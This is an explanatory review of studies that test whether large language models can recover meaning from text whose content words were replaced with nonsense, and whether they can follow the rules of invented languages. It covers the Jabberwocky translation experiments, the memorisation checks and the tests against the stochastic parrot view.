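In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) asked models to translate partly nonsensical text, named after Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", back into ordinary English. They made the text by replacing nouns, verbs and other content words with nonsense, while keeping the word order, the punctuation, endings such as *-ed*, and small words such as *the* and *from*. This is roughly the reverse of a bag of words, which keeps the words but discards their order. In a related paper, *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the example "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which a model translated as "He dragged a spare chair".

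A single sentence like that has countless possible translations, but a long passage has fewer, because each nonsense word has to make sense everywhere it occurs. Lupyan and Yang had GPT-5.1 translate 150 passages of several hundred words each from podcasts, screenplays and fiction. They scored each translation by turning it and the original into vectors with an OpenAI model and measuring how similar the vectors were. The average similarity was 0.59.

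That number means little without a baseline, because a model could write vague fiction every time and its output would still resemble any fiction passage to some extent. Lupyan and Yang therefore compared each translation with a random original of the same genre, which gave an average of 0.43. The difference of 0.16 is evidence that the translations captured something specific to each passage.

It's harder to say how much they captured. The measure works as expected below 0.30 and above 0.70, but Lupyan and Yang found that between those values, a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details. The average score, 0.59, falls in this range.

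#### Memory or reconstruction

A model might recognise a famous text from its punctuation and small words, then recite it. The model did this with a passage from *Great Expectations*, which it restored with a similarity of 0.99. It perfectly recovered only texts it had trained on.

To test whether recognition explained the other results, Lupyan and Yang collected nine pairs of passages on matching topics. One passage in each pair came from a source known to be in the training data, such as Wikipedia, and the other from an unpublished student essay. The translations scored 0.69 on the familiar texts and 0.61 on the new ones, a gap half as large as the 0.16 by which translations beat the baseline in the main test. Lupyan and Yang report that the difference between familiar and new texts was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out an effect of memory.

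The new texts are still strong evidence that the model didn't need to have seen a passage before. It scored 0.92 on one student essay and only 0.54 on a Wikipedia extract about the same topic. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas also used a sports article on the day it was published. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised that the article was about American football and a one-year contract for $12 million, though it named the wrong teams. The replacement had left the numbers unchanged, and a player described as having 88 of one thing for 884 of another is probably a receiver.

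In another case, ChatGPT o3 had to translate a new Reddit post by someone in the Netherlands who wondered whether a kind of bacon was safe to eat raw. It produced a post about whether MSG was safe to eat in the United States. When the researchers restored the word *Netherlands*, the new translation was close to the original, except that the meat was beef instead of bacon.

#### Which clues mattered

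Lupyan and Yang removed the remaining clues in turn. Translations got worse when they deleted auxiliary verbs, auxiliaries and prepositions together, or capitals and numbers, and when they simplified the punctuation. So the model was using at least some of these clues.

The most surprising result was that average similarity stayed practically the same when every content word was replaced with the same word, BLANK, instead of with ordinary nonsense words. With nonsense words, a reader can tell when a word recurs, and recurring words are easier to translate. BLANK removes that clue, along with any chance resemblance between a nonsense word and a real one. Results did vary more with BLANK, as some texts became unrecoverable and others improved.

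In one passage of this kind, a model recovered the point that US federal law overrides state law, and even the example of a Massachusetts law about product labels, though it wrote that the labels were for cigarettes and the original was about hearing aids. The text of BLANKs doesn't mention Massachusetts, so the model must have learned that detail in training, either from text about such cases or from the passage itself.

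None of these conditions scrambled the words, so it's hard to say how much of the meaning came from word order and how much from the small words and endings regardless of their order. A passage with many instances of *she*, *had* and *-ed* is probably a story, whatever order they come in. Comparing within genres partly solves this problem, but small words can also reveal a passage's topic or tone. An evaluator could shuffle the BLANK text and see whether the similarity falls to the baseline, although the strangeness of scrambled text could also lower the similarity.

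These translations contrast with Oba and Sugawara's invented-word test, in which Llama 3.1 scored only slightly above chance. That test used short items, which give a model little context, whereas Lupyan and Yang found that translations of a passage improved as the model saw more of it. They also report that base models can't do the task at all, ordinary assistants do it badly, and only models that reason before answering do it well.

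People find these texts very hard, but they can work out some of the meaning. In an earlier experiment, English speakers read a children's story of about 600 words in which nonsense words had replaced the content words. Afterwards, 38% correctly picked "an insect" as the meaning of *stronk*, which stood for *cricket*, compared with none of those who hadn't read the story.

#### Languages that go against familiar patterns

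Producing familiar English still helps a model do well when it translates nonsense into English. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) therefore designed tasks where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. Their paper, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, disputes the view that language models only reproduce superficial regularities, such as which words or symbols tend to occur together. They described invented languages to the models in plain English, without any examples, and asked for text in those languages. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a base version of Llama, and Qwen with and without reasoning, and collected 50 outputs from each for every task.

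In the first set of tasks, the language consisted of letter pairs that are rare in English. A model that wrote many of them might have been following the instructions or just repeating the prompt. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore added a control prompt that contained the same letter pairs but asked for an ordinary English story. If the models were only repeating the prompt, both prompts should have produced about the same number of rare pairs. The table shows the median percentage of letter pairs in the output that were among these rare pairs, after the researchers removed any commentary around the story.

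| Model | Ordinary story | Ordinary story, rare pairs in the prompt | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.6 |
| OLMo | 0.0 | 0.6 | 70.7 |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0.0 | 2.1 | 62.9 |

For these three models, showing the letter pairs had a small effect and telling the models to use them had a very large one, which rules out simple repetition. Llama did not pass the control, because its median of 0.04% in the invented language was not reliably different from its result with the control prompt.

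In the second set of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. One version of the prompt also required the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the first. Verbs that occur together in English usually have related meanings, so a model that relied on common word patterns would tend to choose related verbs despite this instruction. All the models chose less similar verbs with the instruction than without it, although they marked fewer verbs correctly.

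The third set required translation between two invented languages, with about 15 rules to follow at once. For example, *-qw* marks the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so a model that copies the ending gets the tense wrong. An even harder version, with about 17 rules, used mainly numbers and punctuation, and the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt.

On the first version, all the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did. This is a weak standard because the two languages share their endings, so a model could beat random strings by copying parts of the prompt. The untranslated sentence would be a better baseline. The harder version removes the copying shortcut. On that version, Qwen with reasoning had a median similarity of 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama had 0.

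Qwen with reasoning sometimes matched the answer key exactly, which is much stronger evidence than a high similarity score. To check whether it could have memorised the answers, the researchers searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. They found only one, in unrelated texts. To test directly what surface statistics would predict, they also ran an n-gram model built from such collections on 12 versions of the translation prompts. Its top prediction was a token from the right answer in only one case, and that token was in the wrong position.

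The n-gram model only had to predict the next token, so it only partly represents the superficial strategies a model could use. Zimmerman and colleagues also acknowledge that "superficial" is a matter of degree. A critic could reply that the models matched a more abstract pattern, and the researchers would largely agree, because they think abstraction can grow out of learning patterns. Their results count against the narrower claim that models only reproduce which symbols tend to go together. One model that reliably follows unfamiliar rules is enough to refute that claim for language models in general, but it doesn't show that other models can do the same.
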